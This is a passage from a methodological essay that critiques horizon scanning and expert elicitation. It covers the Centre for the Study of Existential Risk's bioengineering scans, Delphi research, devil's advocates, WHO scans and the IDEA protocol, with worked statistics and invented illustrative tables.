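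The extra work is a fair objection for the long list, where three scores per issue would mean 249 scores instead of 83, but a much weaker one for the shortlist. Panellists already answer a separate question about novelty, so scoring 41 issues separately for likelihood and impact would mean 82 scores, about as many as in the first round. Separate scoring is clearly feasible for a list of 15 issues. In *Enhancing the value of horizon scanning through collaborative review*, twelve conservation organisations scored 15 issues from an earlier scan separately for impact and urgency, and also identified what would make them change their scores.

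Kemp and colleagues gave no evidence that the benefit would be small, and the weak agreement in 2017 is a reason to doubt that it would be. Two panellists may score an issue differently because they disagree about how likely it is, and more evidence could help resolve that. They may also agree on the facts but give novelty different weight, a difference that more evidence would not resolve. The organisers cannot tell from a single score which is the case.

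Comparability between the two scans is not a strong reason for scoring only suitability either. Half the 2020 panellists were new and the 2020 definition of bioengineering was broader, so the scans already differed a good deal. The organisers could also have kept the suitability score and added the others.

The organisers were probably right to leave out uncertainty ranges, though a better reason than the one they gave is that suitability has no true value. It is unclear what a panellist would mean by a range of 400 to 700. A range makes more sense for a defined quantity, such as a cost or a date, and some procedures for eliciting such ranges are designed to limit overconfidence. Leaving out the range does not make panellists less overconfident about their scores. A simpler option would be to ask panellists whether they know the subject well or are relying on the summary, so the organisers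 could see which scores were mostly guesses.

The biggest problem with a single score is that very different issues can receive the same one. In this invented example, a panellist marks each criterion out of 1,000 and takes the average.

| Issue | Plausibility | Novelty | Impact | Suitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An engineered crop disease that could cause a global famine | 100 | 700 | 1,000 | 600 |
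| A new food additive that gives many people a mild rash | 950 | 700 | 150 | 600 |

A government might respond to the crop disease by paying for research into whether it is possible, and to the additive by changing a label. Nobody could tell from two scores of 600 that the issues need such different responses. With the separate marks, the organisers could send every issue with a very high impact to the workshop, however improbable. *Scanning Horizons in Research, Policy and Practice* makes a similar allowance for "wild cards", whose consequences could be so severe that they deserve immediate attention even if they are unlikely.

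In 2017, Wintle and colleagues left some issues off the final list because they were too improbable, too difficult scientifically or too far off. One was xenobiology, the attempt to build organisms with a biochemistry not found in nature. They acknowledged that these same qualities can make an issue a good subject for a horizon scan, and suggested a separate process for such issues. They also left out extreme risks from small groups with malicious intent, because bioengineers were already discussing them widely. These choices fit the scan's aims, but they removed some of the subjects that matter most to a centre for existential risk. The organisers warned that the final 20 were not necessarily the most important issues.

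The peer reviewers wanted clearer priorities and asked the organisers to imagine advising a funder with an extra $50 million to spend on synthetic biology. In response, the organisers grouped the issues by when they might become relevant, and said that priorities within those groups would depend on the organisation using the list.

A better argument for the single score than the ones the 2020 organisers gave is that ranking issues from separate marks requires a formula, and the choice of formula affects the result. In the example above, averaging the marks produces a tie. Treating them as proportions and multiplying them gives about 0.07 for the crop disease and 0.10 for the additive, so the rash ranks above the famine. With a single score, each panellist makes this trade-off personally instead of having one formula applied to everybody.

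Organisers could instead publish the marks side by side. *Scanning Horizons in Research, Policy and Practice* advises panels to judge issues on less subjective criteria than importance, such as the likelihood of something happening within a given time. The suitability score does not follow this advice, because it includes impact. The guide also describes formal analysis of likelihood and consequences as most suitable for issues that are similarly well defined, such as two invasive species. The issues on a long list that includes both gene editing and patent law are not, so a single score is a reasonable way to cut the list in half. Separate marks make more sense for the shortlist, once panellists have looked into the evidence.

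## Discussing the shortlist and scoring again

For the 2020 bioengineering scan, the organisers sent panellists the 41 shortlisted issues on 13 September 2019, giving them just under four weeks to prepare for the workshop in Cambridge on 9 October. At the workshop, the panellists spent about ten minutes on each issue, or nearly seven hours in total.

### The rules of the workshop

Kemp and colleagues assigned each issue at least two "cynics", panellists who researched and questioned an issue that someone else had proposed. Without cynics, the proposer might be the only person who knew much about the issue, and everyone else would have to take the proposer's word for it. In the 2017 scan, Wintle and colleagues had similarly given each issue two or three investigators, most of whom were not experts in it. An outsider is less likely to share specialists' enthusiasm for their own work, but may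 miss a flaw that a specialist would spot.

Proposers had to stay silent until at least three other people had spoken. This keeps an enthusiastic proposer from setting the tone and lets the cynics open with a more neutral account. The rule only partly addresses the "loud voice" effect, which the article's peer reviewers called the main deficiency of the process, though they thought the rule had addressed it. It doesn't restrain a forceful cynic or a senior professor with firm views on all 41 issues, so the facilitator has to manage those people.

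The ten-minute slots stop the panel from spending an hour on a topic everyone enjoys and then rushing through the last dozen. But ten minutes may be too short to correct a misunderstanding that most of the panel shares.

Panellists then scored the issues again, anonymously, so that nobody had to disagree with the group publicly. The organisers wanted them to agree on what the terms meant, but not on how good the issues were. In CSER's account of the classic Delphi technique, by contrast, panellists with extreme answers must justify them, and the organisers hope that the group's answers will converge.

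Finally, the panel looked at the top 20 together and could propose changes. The 2020 panel made none. In 2017 the panel merged one issue into another, which moved the 21st-ranked issue into the top 20, and voted to replace "brain–machine interfaces" because it was outside the scan's scope. Open discussion can bring back group pressure, but it can also help the panel find overlaps that don't show up in a ranking.

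### How much the ranking changed

Eleven of the final 20 issues in 2020 had ranked outside the top 20 in the first round, including four of the final top five. Kemp and colleagues took this as a sign that discussion had changed panellists' views.

It is a very large change. Suppose the organisers had instead drawn 20 of the 41 shortlisted issues out of a hat. Because 21 of the 41 had been outside the first-round top 20, the expected number from that group would be

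20 × 21 ÷ 41 ≈ 10.2.

The actual number was 11, so an issue's place in the upper or lower half of the shortlist did not indicate whether it would reach the final list. A random draw would put at least four issues from the lower half in the top five about 19% of the time, so the top-five result is less surprising than it looks.

The workshop probably overturned the first-round order to some extent, but that order was probably also somewhat unreliable from the start. The shortlist contained only the better-scoring half of the issues, and the organisers of the 2017 scan had found that they could not reliably separate issues with neighbouring scores.

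A third possibility is that different people were voting. Only 25 of the 38 panellists attended the workshop. (The published novelty percentages fit 34 answers better than 38, so a few people may not have returned a first-round score sheet either.) It is possible to estimate roughly how much the absences mattered. Suppose that the 13 absentees were a random selection and that the other 25 gave exactly the same scores as before. If *r* is the average correlation between two panellists' scores, the correlation between the average score of all *n* panellists and that of the *m* who attended is

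√[(*r* + (1 − *r*) ÷ *n*) ÷ (*r* + (1 − *r*) ÷ *m*)].

With *n* = 38, *m* = 25 and the 2017 panel's *r* of about 0.11, the answer is about 0.96. That is high, but many shortlisted issues had similar scores, so small changes could still reorder them. If the average scores followed a bell curve, about three of the final 20 would have come from outside the first-round top 20 without anyone changing their mind.

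So the absences could plausibly explain about three of the 11 changes, or more if the absentees had distinctive views. The absentees included all the panellists from Peru, Zambia and Malaysia. Otherwise the two groups looked similar. The share of social scientists and humanities scholars fell only from 39% to 36%, and the share of women rose from 45% to 52%. But people with similar backgrounds can score issues very differently, as the weak agreement in 2017 suggests. Absence also affects the discussion. If the 13 absentees had proposed their share of the shortlist, about 14 issues would have had no proposer in the room to answer the cynics.

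The organisers could have measured this effect by recalculating the first-round ranking from the attendees' score sheets alone. Future organisers could also ask panellists to rescore the shortlist in the morning, before the discussion begins. Any change in the afternoon scores would then be much easier to attribute to the discussion.

The workshop did little to steer the panel towards unfamiliar issues. The average novelty score fell from 70.5% to 69.0%, equivalent to about half an answer out of 34. The median fell further, from 73.5% to about 68%, but that is still only two answers.

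None of this shows whether the second ranking was better than the first. People change their minds in response to bad information too. Sackman described a 1938 study in which McGregor asked 246 people to predict the next year's membership of the US Communist Party. The middle half of their answers ran from 100,000 to 1,000,000. McGregor then gave them past membership figures that were five times too high, and 76% of them predicted between 150,000 and 200,000. He gave a separate group the correct figures, which put the latest membership at 35,100, and 83% of that group predicted between 30,000 and 40,000. The false figures produced almost as much agreement as the correct ones. Similarly, a cynic who has read one confident but mistaken paper could move an issue as far up the ranking as a cynic who has read a sound one.

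Agreement among panellists is some evidence of accuracy. In the RAND experiments, Dalkey found that groups whose answers were more spread out tended to make larger errors. But the correlation between spread and error on individual questions was only 0.26, and a panel can agree and be wrong. In an exercise by Olaf Helmer, which Sackman counted as a Delphi study, seven panellists converged over four rounds on Adlai Stevenson as the winner of the 1952 US presidential election, which Dwight Eisenhower won.

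Unlike an election forecast, a horizon scan has no set date on which its results can be checked. Because Kemp and colleagues published both rankings, other researchers could wait some years and compare the 11 issues that the second round promoted with the 11 that they displaced. If the promoted issues turned out to matter more, that would be some evidence that the workshop improved the list, though it would not separate the effect of discussion from that of attendance.

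### The devil's advocates

The 2020 organisers also secretly appointed devil's advocates. They asked two panellists to propose more speculative issues with potentially transformative effects, and two others to argue against the prevailing view at the workshop. They did this because most forecasting methods are poor at finding unlikely events that would have very large effects. Panellists who want their submissions to do well have a reason to leave such events out.

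The first pair proposed nine issues, which did better than average at both stages.

| Stage | Devil's advocates' issues | All issues |
|---|---|---|
| Long list | 9 | 83 |
| Shortlist | 6 (67%) | 41 (49%) |
| Final list | 4 (44%) | 20 (24%) |

Kemp and colleagues called the devil's advocates "disproportionately successful", noting that these two people supplied four of the final 20 issues, while the panel of 38 as a whole averaged about one for every two people. But the two had also submitted nine issues between them, while the other 36 panellists averaged about two each after the organisers merged duplicates. It is fairer to compare success rates per issue, as in the table, which shows a smaller advantage.

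Nine issues are also too few to establish that the advantage is real. If the organisers had picked nine of the 83 issues at random, at least six would have reached the shortlist about 23% of the time, and at least four would have reached the final list about 14% of the time. With four of the nine reaching the final list, the 95% confidence interval for the long-run success rate is about 14% to 79%, which includes the 24% rate for all issues. These calculations also treat the nine issues as independent, although they came from only two people. Two unusually well-read panellists might have done as well without a special role.

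The evidence on novelty is no stronger. About 68% of panellists had heard of the devil's advocates' issues, compared with 70% for issues overall. Kemp and colleagues noted that the figure falls to 61% without the two best-known of these, but removing the two most familiar issues from any small set will make the rest look more novel.

Success rate is an odd way to judge the devil's advocates, because the organisers wanted them to propose issues that an ordinary panel would be inclined to reject as too speculative. If the panel accepted these issues more readily than the others, it may have been unusually open-minded, or the issues may not have been very speculative. A better measure would be whether the devil's advocates proposed anything important that nobody else would have submitted. Organisers could get some idea of this by asking the rest of the panel, after the scan, whether they had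 considered submitting the same issues.

Kemp and colleagues gave no separate results for the two people who argued against the prevailing view at the workshop. Psychological research gives some reason to doubt that this role works as well as real disagreement. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared groups in which someone sincerely held a minority view with groups in which someone played devil's advocate. In the three versions of the role they tested, the others knew that the person privately agreed with the assigned position, knew that the person disagreed with it, or did not know either way. Groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups with any version of the role.

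Secrecy might reduce this problem. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explained that people cannot argue properly with someone who is pretending. Panellists at the bioengineering workshop didn't know who was pretending, so they may have responded as they would to a sincere opponent. Nemeth also said that one person challenging a unanimous majority, even mistakenly, frees others to speak. But a secret devil's advocate still has to invent objections that a sincere dissenter would already have. CSER recommends secret devil's advocates as a remedy for groupthink. They are a reasonable precaution that takes little effort, but the 2020 scan provides very little evidence that they work.

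### Sackman's criticism and the comparison with meetings

The best-known attack on this whole family of methods came from Sackman, in a 1974 report for RAND and a book the following year. He mainly objected that Delphi aggregates raw opinion and presents it as systematic prediction. He said panellists answered vague questions quickly, saw the group's median and moved towards it, producing a consensus that could be mistaken for a finding. He timed himself answering one questionnaire's 207 items in 65 minutes, about 19 seconds each, then told its director that he had no confidence in his answers. He also thought that keeping experts apart suppressed the open argument that a new subject most needs.

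The Centre's workshops avoid several of these faults. Cynics have weeks to look into an issue, panellists argue face to face, and the organisers do not ask for consensus. Sackman suggested combining questionnaires with personal confrontation and with opposing positions developed on purpose, which is fairly close to what happened in Cambridge. He also complained that anonymous experts were accountable to nobody. The bioengineering panellists are named on the published paper, but their scores are anonymous.

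Sackman's central charge is harder to answer, because a list of 20 issues is still aggregated opinion, however carefully the panel discussed them. Kemp and colleagues accepted that the results reflect the people who took part. But they also sorted the issues by when they would become most relevant (within five years, in five to ten years, or later), and those dates are loosely worded predictions of the kind Sackman criticised.

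Defenders of Delphi usually reply that somebody has to set priorities before there is much evidence, and that without a structured method the job often falls to an ordinary committee, which they think would do it worse. *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed the experiments. Delphi groups outperformed ordinary interacting groups in five studies, did worse in one and tied in two. In twelve studies they also outperformed a simple average of estimates from people who had not interacted, while they did worse in two and tied in two. The review found no consistent evidence that Delphi was better than other structured procedures.

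Delphi's five-to-one score against meetings is encouraging but rests on few studies. Even if the two methods were equally good, Delphi would win at least five of six decided comparisons about 11% of the time. Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, removed two studies that had not measured accuracy on numerical questions, which cut the score to three to one.

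Sackman had already argued that some of the early experiments were unfair to meetings. Dalkey had chosen discussion leaders at random, and the meetings in a study by Campbell had no leader and had to discuss each item for a fixed time. A competent chair might have changed the results. In another early study, on estimating the effort needed for a software project, face-to-face groups did substantially better than Delphi.

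Graefe and Armstrong compared four methods in a larger test with 227 students in 44 small groups. Each group estimated ten percentages, such as the share of Americans aged 65 and over in 2000. One of the methods, the nominal group technique, follows the same order as the Cambridge workshop: private estimates, open discussion, then private estimates again.

| Method | Average error (percentage points) |
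|---|---|
| Delphi | 5.62 |
| Nominal group technique | 5.92 |
| Prediction market | 7.07 |
| Ordinary meeting | 7.21 |

The differences between the four methods were not statistically significant. Delphi's improvement over a simple average of its members' first estimates was significant, but the nominal groups' improvement was not. Participants liked the nominal groups best, but Graefe and Armstrong warned that there is no evidence linking satisfaction with accuracy. Panellists may therefore leave a workshop feeling that the discussion was productive even if it did not make their judgements more accurate.

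One of Dalkey's experiments also used a format similar to the workshop's. After two rounds of private estimates, 23 people discussed 20 questions in groups of two or three and then estimated privately again. The overall median became more accurate on nine questions and less accurate on eight, and it stayed the same on three, so the discussion made almost no difference to accuracy on balance.

These results apply only partly to horizon scans. The experiments mostly measured the accuracy of numerical estimates, which may be a poor guide to whether discussion helps a panel choose issues. The students in these two experiments also relied on what they already knew, whereas cynics bring new evidence to the meeting.

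The most important difference, which may favour the workshop, is that Graefe and Armstrong deliberately chose questions on which nobody was likely to have special knowledge, whereas a scan's panellists know different things. Graefe and Armstrong expected structured methods to do better in groups with such varied knowledge. An earlier study by Gustafson and colleagues found that estimating, talking and estimating again beat both ordinary meetings and Delphi, but later studies found no difference.

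RAND did not follow Sackman's advice to drop the method. In *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels*, Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues (2023) described Delphi as a gold standard for consulting experts, particularly in medicine, where researchers use the group's consensus as a form of evidence. Sackman's objection was that people treat consensus as evidence, and the method's wide use does not answer it. The objection applies more strongly to the Centre's scans when readers take a place on the list as a finding that the danger is real than when the organisers present the list as subjects to investigate.

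## Applying horizon scans to technological risk

Panellists in a conservation scan look for anything that could affect biodiversity, from weight-loss drugs to drone cables. In the bioengineering scans, panellists instead started from one area of technology and asked how it might affect society.

Open-ended outcomes are harder to score. Wintle and colleagues pointed out that bioengineering may affect society directly, through medicine or the environment, or indirectly, by changing what funders support and how governments regulate research. Their panel also looked up to 20 years ahead, compared with 5–10 years in the 2026 conservation scan.

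The people who know a technology best often have a stake in it. Members of the 2020 bioengineering panel declared patents, company shares and consultancy work for the chemical company BASF. Excluding such people would deprive a panel of much of its knowledge, which makes the cynics' role more important.

### Two lists with little in common

| | 2017 scan | 2020 scan |
|---|---|---|
| Panel | 27 people from Britain and the United States | 38 people from six continents, 19 of them new |
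| Scope | Engineering techniques applied to biological systems | A broader definition, including influences such as funding |
| Long list, shortlist, final list | 70, 34, 20 | 83, 41, 20 |
| Final issues expected to matter within 5 years, in 5–10 years, and later | 5, 10, 5 | 5, 9, 6 |

The two final lists differ in emphasis. About six of the 2017 issues were mainly about crime, security or defence, including illegal drugs made with engineered organisms, corporate espionage, and attacks on the software that runs automated laboratories. In 2020 only two were mainly about misuse: malicious uses of brain-altering chemicals, and government use of DNA databases for surveillance. Six of the 2020 issues involved plants or farming, such as crops for changing climates and plants that clean contaminated soil.

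A panel's expertise does not necessarily explain which topics its scan favours. The panel for the 2017 scan had more expertise in food, agriculture and the environment than in health, yet its final list leaned towards medicine. Wintle and colleagues suggested that this reflected the importance society places on health and the money invested in it.

No issue appears on both lists in the same form. Eight subjects recur if the comparison is generous.

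| Subject | 2017 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Gene drives (genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population) | New ways to limit their spread | Use against farm pests |
| Medicines from plants | Vaccines and other therapies | Edible vaccines |
| Small-scale drug-making | Start-ups and community laboratories | Decentralised development and manufacture |
| Replacement organs | Printed or grown on scaffolds | Taken from gene-edited pigs |
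| Communities of microbes | Treatments for people | Uses in farming |
| Photosynthesis and carbon | Fuel production and crop yields | Carbon storage |
| Automated laboratories | Information security | Access through outsourcing |
| Military and state use | Defence funding of research | Malicious use of brain-altering chemicals |

The first three pairs are close matches. The other five pairs each share a subject, but a government might respond quite differently to the two issues in a pair. The overlap is therefore between three and eight issues out of 20.

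Kemp and colleagues gave three likely reasons for the difference: a wider definition of bioengineering, a panel that was half new, and changes in research and the world. The wider definition directly explains only a little of the difference, as they identified two issues that the 2017 scope would have excluded, implants that imitate neurons and the governance of cognitive enhancement. The implants also illustrate the third reason, because all the research behind them dated from the previous three years.

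Panellists were instructed to favour novel issues, and half of them had helped to write the 2017 list, so choosing the same 20 issues again would have meant ignoring their instructions. The method is partly meant to produce low overlap between successive scans, so low overlap is weak evidence that the method is unreliable.

It is no evidence that the method is reliable either. The reliability of about 0.7 estimated earlier was for a second panel scoring the same long list. Here the panels also wrote different long lists, which adds variation before anyone scores anything. A rough calculation gives a sense of the scale. If two panels each drew 20 issues at random from the same pool of *N* equally good candidates, the expected overlap would be

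20 × 20 ÷ *N*.

An overlap of eight suggests a pool of about 50, and an overlap of three suggests about 133. Each list would then contain 15% to 40% of the issues that deserved a place. These estimates assume that panels choose at random, which real panels do not, and the preference for novelty reduces the overlap, making the pool look larger than it is. Even so, a technology missing from one list may be important.

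The organisers could have learned more by adding the 20 issues from 2017 to the 2020 long list and having the new panel score them for plausibility and impact, but not novelty. If the old issues had still scored well, the change in the list would have come mostly from new submissions and the search for novelty. If they had scored badly, either the panels disagreed or the issues had become outdated. Two panels would have to run the same scan at the same time to separate those two explanations.

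### Collecting questions instead of issues

*80 questions for UK biological security* (Kemp, Aldridge and colleagues, 2021) describes a variant of horizon scanning that produces questions for researchers to answer, rather than a list of issues that deserve attention. The British government's 2018 biological security strategy covered natural outbreaks, accidents and deliberate attacks, but it did not specify the research needed to carry it out.

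The organisers invited 59 experts, and 41 agreed to take part. Most came from universities, but the group also included a parliamentarian, someone from business and staff from five government agencies. The officials could judge which questions mattered for policy, and the researchers could remove those the literature had already answered. Each participant submitted between 5 and 25 questions. The participants consulted another 168 people, 60 of whom contributed questions directly. After merging duplicates, the organisers had 450 questions in six categories.

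A good question in this exercise had to be one that a realistic study could answer, and the answer had to be factual and not depend on anyone's values. Participants were also told to include a subject, an intervention and a measurable outcome. These criteria are stricter than "plausible, novel and important", and a reader can check whether each question meets them.

Participants then voted for the best 10% of the questions in any category they knew enough about. Of the 32 who voted, seven voted in one category and eight voted in all six. Those eight cast 48 of the 103 category ballots (47%), so generalists had far more influence than specialists at this stage. This did limited harm because the votes only informed the workshop discussion.

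At the workshop in July 2019, 35 participants worked in small groups to reword questions and sort them into gold, silver and bronze. Unlike in the bioengineering scans, the facilitators sought consensus on each question and held majority votes only in the final session. Participants began that session with 80 gold questions, demoted 11 and promoted 11 others.

Some of the resulting questions meet the standard well. One is which actions would most effectively get people to comply with quarantine, which researchers could study by comparing actual measures. Others don't meet it. "How do we manage 'information hazards'?" has no defined intervention or outcome, and a question about who decides what counts as potentially dangerous research is partly about values. Kemp and colleagues acknowledged that participants in such exercises tend to prefer general questions to specific ones, and said the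 facilitators had aimed for a mixture.

They also acknowledged that nobody on the panel specialised in laboratory safety or antibiotic resistance, and that they had taken no specific steps to find neglected questions about unlikely but severe events. They were still confident that a comparably diverse group would produce similar results, but they did not test this, and the two bioengineering lists give some reason for doubt. Research questions may be more stable than issues, though, because a question stays useful after more people have heard of it.

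### The World Health Organization's scans

Researchers from the Centre have also helped the World Health Organization (WHO) run two scans. The first, published in 2021, was about dual-use research, which scientists intend to be beneficial but others could misuse to cause harm. The Centre says the report was prepared by Luke Kemp, who also led the 2020 bioengineering scan. A group of experts looked two decades ahead and chose 15 priorities. One, quoted in Research Professional News' *As concerns grow over bioweapons, there is a need for more scrutiny*, was that the surge in funding for Covid-19 research might lead to better countermeasures but also to the discovery of more virulent strains. Another was the lack of a global framework for governing dual-use research.

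The second scan covered public health more generally. According to WHO's *Emerging trends and technologies* (2022), 29 experts submitted 68 proposals, which the organisers merged into 58. The panel cut these to 27 and then to 15. Because of the pandemic, the discussion took place on an online forum, with two live two-hour sessions. Only 16 of the 29 experts took part in that stage.

The topics on the final list, which include vaccine distribution, misinformation and telemedicine, are much more familiar than those in the conservation scans. The panel placed telemedicine in the group expected to become prominent in ten years or more, although its use had already surged during the pandemic.

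WHO reported that at least 60% of the panel had heard of each shortlisted issue, so the whole shortlist would have counted as too familiar under the conservation scan's 55% rule. WHO attributed this bias against novel issues to a general weakness of Delphi-like methods. A simpler explanation is that panellists scored issues for impact and plausibility but not for novelty, which gave well-known problems an advantage. Whether panellists had heard of an issue was recorded separately and did not affect its score. This was not necessarily a mistake, since WHO said it aimed to set priorities rather than find highly novel developments, but the result is closer to a list of priorities than to a horizon scan.

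The organisers also gave panellists a summary of six earlier foresight exercises, including both of the Centre's bioengineering scans. The same briefing pack included a training document that warned panellists against relying too heavily on the first information they received. Some issues appear on both the WHO list and the Centre's earlier lists. "Genetically engineered phage therapy", which uses modified viruses to kill bacteria, appears under that title on the 2020 bioengineering list and the WHO list. Treatments based on the body's microbes appear on the 2017 list and the WHO list. These matches are not independent confirmation that the issues matter, because panellists were given the summary of earlier scans and three of the 16 people in the later stages of the WHO scan had also been on the 2020 panel.

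### Scanning and artificial intelligence

None of the scans took AI itself as its subject, and AI appears on these lists mainly as a tool for other work. The 2017 panel expected software to design and analyse biological experiments. The 2020 panel pointed to machine learning that predicts protein structures, and the WHO panel chose machine learning for finding new antibiotics.

The Centre does not appear to have published a comparable scan of AI risks. In 2020 Kemp and colleagues suggested studying bioengineering alongside AI as a possible extension of their work.

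The Centre's best-known work on the misuse of AI, the 2018 report *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, borrowed from horizon scanning by pooling ideas from experts in different fields about what might be coming. It grew partly out of a two-day workshop in Oxford, which Avin chaired with Miles Brundage of the Future of Humanity Institute. Its 26 authors included Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who took part in both bioengineering scans. The report looks about five years ahead and describes how people might use AI in digital, physical and political attacks. But it contains no scores or list of discarded ideas, so readers cannot tell how widely the authors supported each scenario or what they left out.

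Centre researchers later recommended a similar combination for technology in general. *Submission of Evidence to The Cabinet Office Enquiry* (Hobson, Sundaram and colleagues, 2022) advised regular elicitation exercises with varied experts for near-term developments, and suggested adding a "red team", a group that thinks like an attacker, to widen the range of scenarios.

The repeated scans of AI and biology published in 2026 under the AIxBio Global Forum, an international biosecurity initiative, are designed differently from the Centre's. They cover only the overlap between the two fields, so they are not a full scan of AI risks either. Repeating a scan is particularly useful for AI because a single list quickly goes out of date. The 2020 bioengineering scan was published more than seven months after its workshop, and the 80 questions almost 18 months after theirs. Such delays matter less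 for pig organs than for AI models, which developers may replace several times a year.

### Most of the issues are not catastrophic

In a 2021 news report, *Experts 'scan horizon' to help prepare governments for next major biosecurity threat*, Kemp described the 2020 list as running from the "promising to the petrifying". Many of the summaries cover benefits and the obstacles to achieving them, such as cost, regulation and unequal access. None explains how its subject could kill a tenth of humanity. The phage therapy summary mentions a potential global catastrophic risk, antibiotic resistance, but the therapy is a possible remedy for it.

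This is an odd result for a centre devoted to existential risk, but there is a reasonable defence of it. Suppose that a disaster needs three independent failures, with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃. Its overall probability is

*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃,

so a development that doubles any one of these doubles the total. The 2020 list includes laboratories that run experiments ordered over the internet, sometimes without asking what they are for. That is not a catastrophe in itself, but it might make one of the necessary failures more likely.

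The weakness of this defence is that almost any development could contribute to some disaster, and a scan does not show which ones do, or by how much. Kemp and colleagues suggested that later exercises could concentrate on catastrophic risks and use fault trees, diagrams that start with a disaster and work backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. Organisers could also change the guiding question to ask which little-known developments would remove a safeguard against a global catastrophe. That would probably produce fewer issues about healthcare costs, but it would also rely more on speculative judgements that are hard to check.

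### When the list itself is a hazard

An information hazard is knowledge whose spread could cause harm or help someone cause it. A published list of possible misuses can be one, and the risk is greater because horizon scans select issues that are novel, plausible and important. A misuse that meets these criteria is more likely to give a potential attacker a new idea than a threat that is already widely discussed.

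The usual argument for publishing misuse risks is that defenders also need the information, and they far outnumber attackers. Panels can also summarise what may become possible without explaining how to do it. Most of the misuse issues on the bioengineering lists are summarised this way, with citations to research that was already public. But a list can still help attackers by bringing scattered ideas together, which saves them time, and by showing which ideas a panel judged plausible.

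Publishing the score sheets, as in 2020, makes a scan easier to check. But organisers of a scan on deliberate attacks might reasonably withhold some of the data, since the rejected issues could be as sensitive as the published ones. The 2020 paper does not describe a separate review of the list for information hazards.

Scientific publishers have procedures that organisers could adapt. At a meeting in September 2025, publishers and editors discussed author declarations, expert review and ways to escalate difficult cases, as described in WHO's *Governance of dual-use research*. Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025) proposed disclosure guidelines in *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*. The simplest version for a scan would be for two or three people with security expertise to read the long list before it goes to the whole panel. They could make some summaries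 less specific, or send the most sensitive issues privately to the relevant agency. A check at publication would be too late to keep an idea within a small group, because dozens of panellists would already have read it and might have discussed it with colleagues.

### Who has used the results

Scans in other fields have influenced funding. Wintle and colleagues reported that a scan of Antarctic science led to plans for the technology and access the research would need, and that these plans then guided national investment. Britain's Natural Environment Research Council also drew on the annual conservation scans in its strategic planning. Neither example is evidence that the Centre's own scans have affected decisions.

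WHO made the clearest documented use of the Centre's lists. It gave both bioengineering scans to its public health panel and cited the 2020 scan on genetic surveillance. It also adopted the method for its public health scan, on which Kemp worked as a consultant. It is harder to show that the results changed anything WHO did. WHO said it was already working on several of the topics its panel had chosen, so later action on them would not prove that the scan had an effect.

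The dual-use scan may have had more influence. WHO was developing guidance on the subject when the scan came out, and two of the report's four authors, Soatiana Rajatonirina and Anna Laura Ross, also worked on the guidance. WHO's *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022) includes a box on the role of foresight in managing biological risks. The shared staff make some influence likely, but their involvement is not evidence that any particular recommendation came from the scan.

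In Britain, the record consists mainly of evidence that researchers submitted to Parliament and the government. Rios Rojas led a submission on foresight methods to a House of Lords committee on risk planning, recommending that the government make more use of such studies. Hobson and colleagues told the Cabinet Office that they and their collaborators had run 26 horizon scans. They proposed a national body to coordinate biological security, with regular scans among its core activities. The government had already rejected a parliamentary committee's recommendation for a similar centre. It published a new biological security strategy in 2023, but publication alone does not show that the submission influenced the strategy.

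Hobson and colleagues also cited both bioengineering scans to support a claim that advances in biotechnology raise significant concerns about the spread of biological weapons. The summaries in those scans review published research, so they give the claim some support. But the panels had not measured how much any issue increased the danger. Hobson and colleagues were therefore treating suggestions partly as findings, which was Sackman's worry about Delphi.

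A decision that refers to a particular result, such as a funder's call for research that quotes one of the 80 questions, would be better evidence of uptake. Organisers could ask the officials who took part to report any such decisions a year or two later. Officials from five government agencies helped write the 80 questions, so asking them would have taken little more than a few emails.

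## Eliciting probabilities and quantities from experts

An official can use a list of 20 emerging issues to decide what to look into, but finding out how likely each issue is and how large it could become requires asking experts for numbers. The Centre prefers to do this with the numerical version of the IDEA protocol, which was developed in response to the Australian government's requests for help with biosecurity decisions. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, including Wintle, sets out the steps.

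### From a question to a combined estimate

The organisers start by writing a question that everyone will read in the same way. For example, "How many British universities will own at least one working benchtop DNA printer on 31 December 2028?" specifies a unit, a place and a date, while "How common will DNA printers be in a few years?" leaves all three unclear. Hemming and colleagues recommend that at least two subject experts, preferably from outside the panel, check the draft.

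They also recommend a panel of 10 to 20 people, since groups improve little beyond 6 to 12 members. Age, experience and publications do not reliably predict who will estimate well, so panellists mainly need to understand the question. Before the discussion, panellists may consult anyone except each other. The organisers hold back most background data until then, because people tend to anchor on any figure they see, as McGregor's subjects did with the false Communist Party figures.

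Each panellist then privately gives four numbers, in this order:

1. the lowest plausible value
2. the highest plausible value
3. a best guess
4. how confident they are, from 50% to 100%, that the truth lies between the first two.

Asking for the lowest and highest estimates first makes people consider evidence in both directions before they settle on a best guess. For the probability of a single event, the organisers ask only for these three estimates and omit the confidence level, because it would be a probability about a probability.

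A 50% interval and a 90% interval are not comparable, so the analyst converts them all to one level, usually 80% or 90%. If a panellist gives a lowest value *L*, a best guess *B*, a highest value *U* and a confidence *C*, the interval at the common level *S* runs from

*B* − (*B* − *L*) × *S* ÷ *C* to *B* + (*U* − *B*) × *S* ÷ *C*.

In this invented example, four panellists answer the question about DNA printers.

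| Panellist | Lowest | Best | Highest | Confidence | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 50% | 4 to 52 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80% | 20 to 60 |
| 3 | 5 | 15 | 45 | 100% | 7 to 39 |
| 4 | 90 | 120 | 150 | 60% | 80 to 160 |

For Panellist 1, *S* ÷ *C* is 1.6, so the interval runs from 20 − 16 = 4 to 20 + 32 = 52. The analyst averages each column across the panel, which gives a best estimate of about 49 universities and an interval of 28 to 78.

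The panellists then see a graph of everyone's answers under code names, and a facilitator asks what could make the true number high or low. In the discussion, Panellist 4 turns out to have counted printers instead of universities, and Panellist 2 mentions a grant scheme that would pay for several machines. In the second private round, Panellist 4 answers 21, 30 and 45 with the same 60% confidence, and Panellist 1 moves up to 15, 25 and 45. The other two don't change their answers, and nobody asks them to. The final estimate is about 28 universities, with an 80% interval of roughly 14 to 52.

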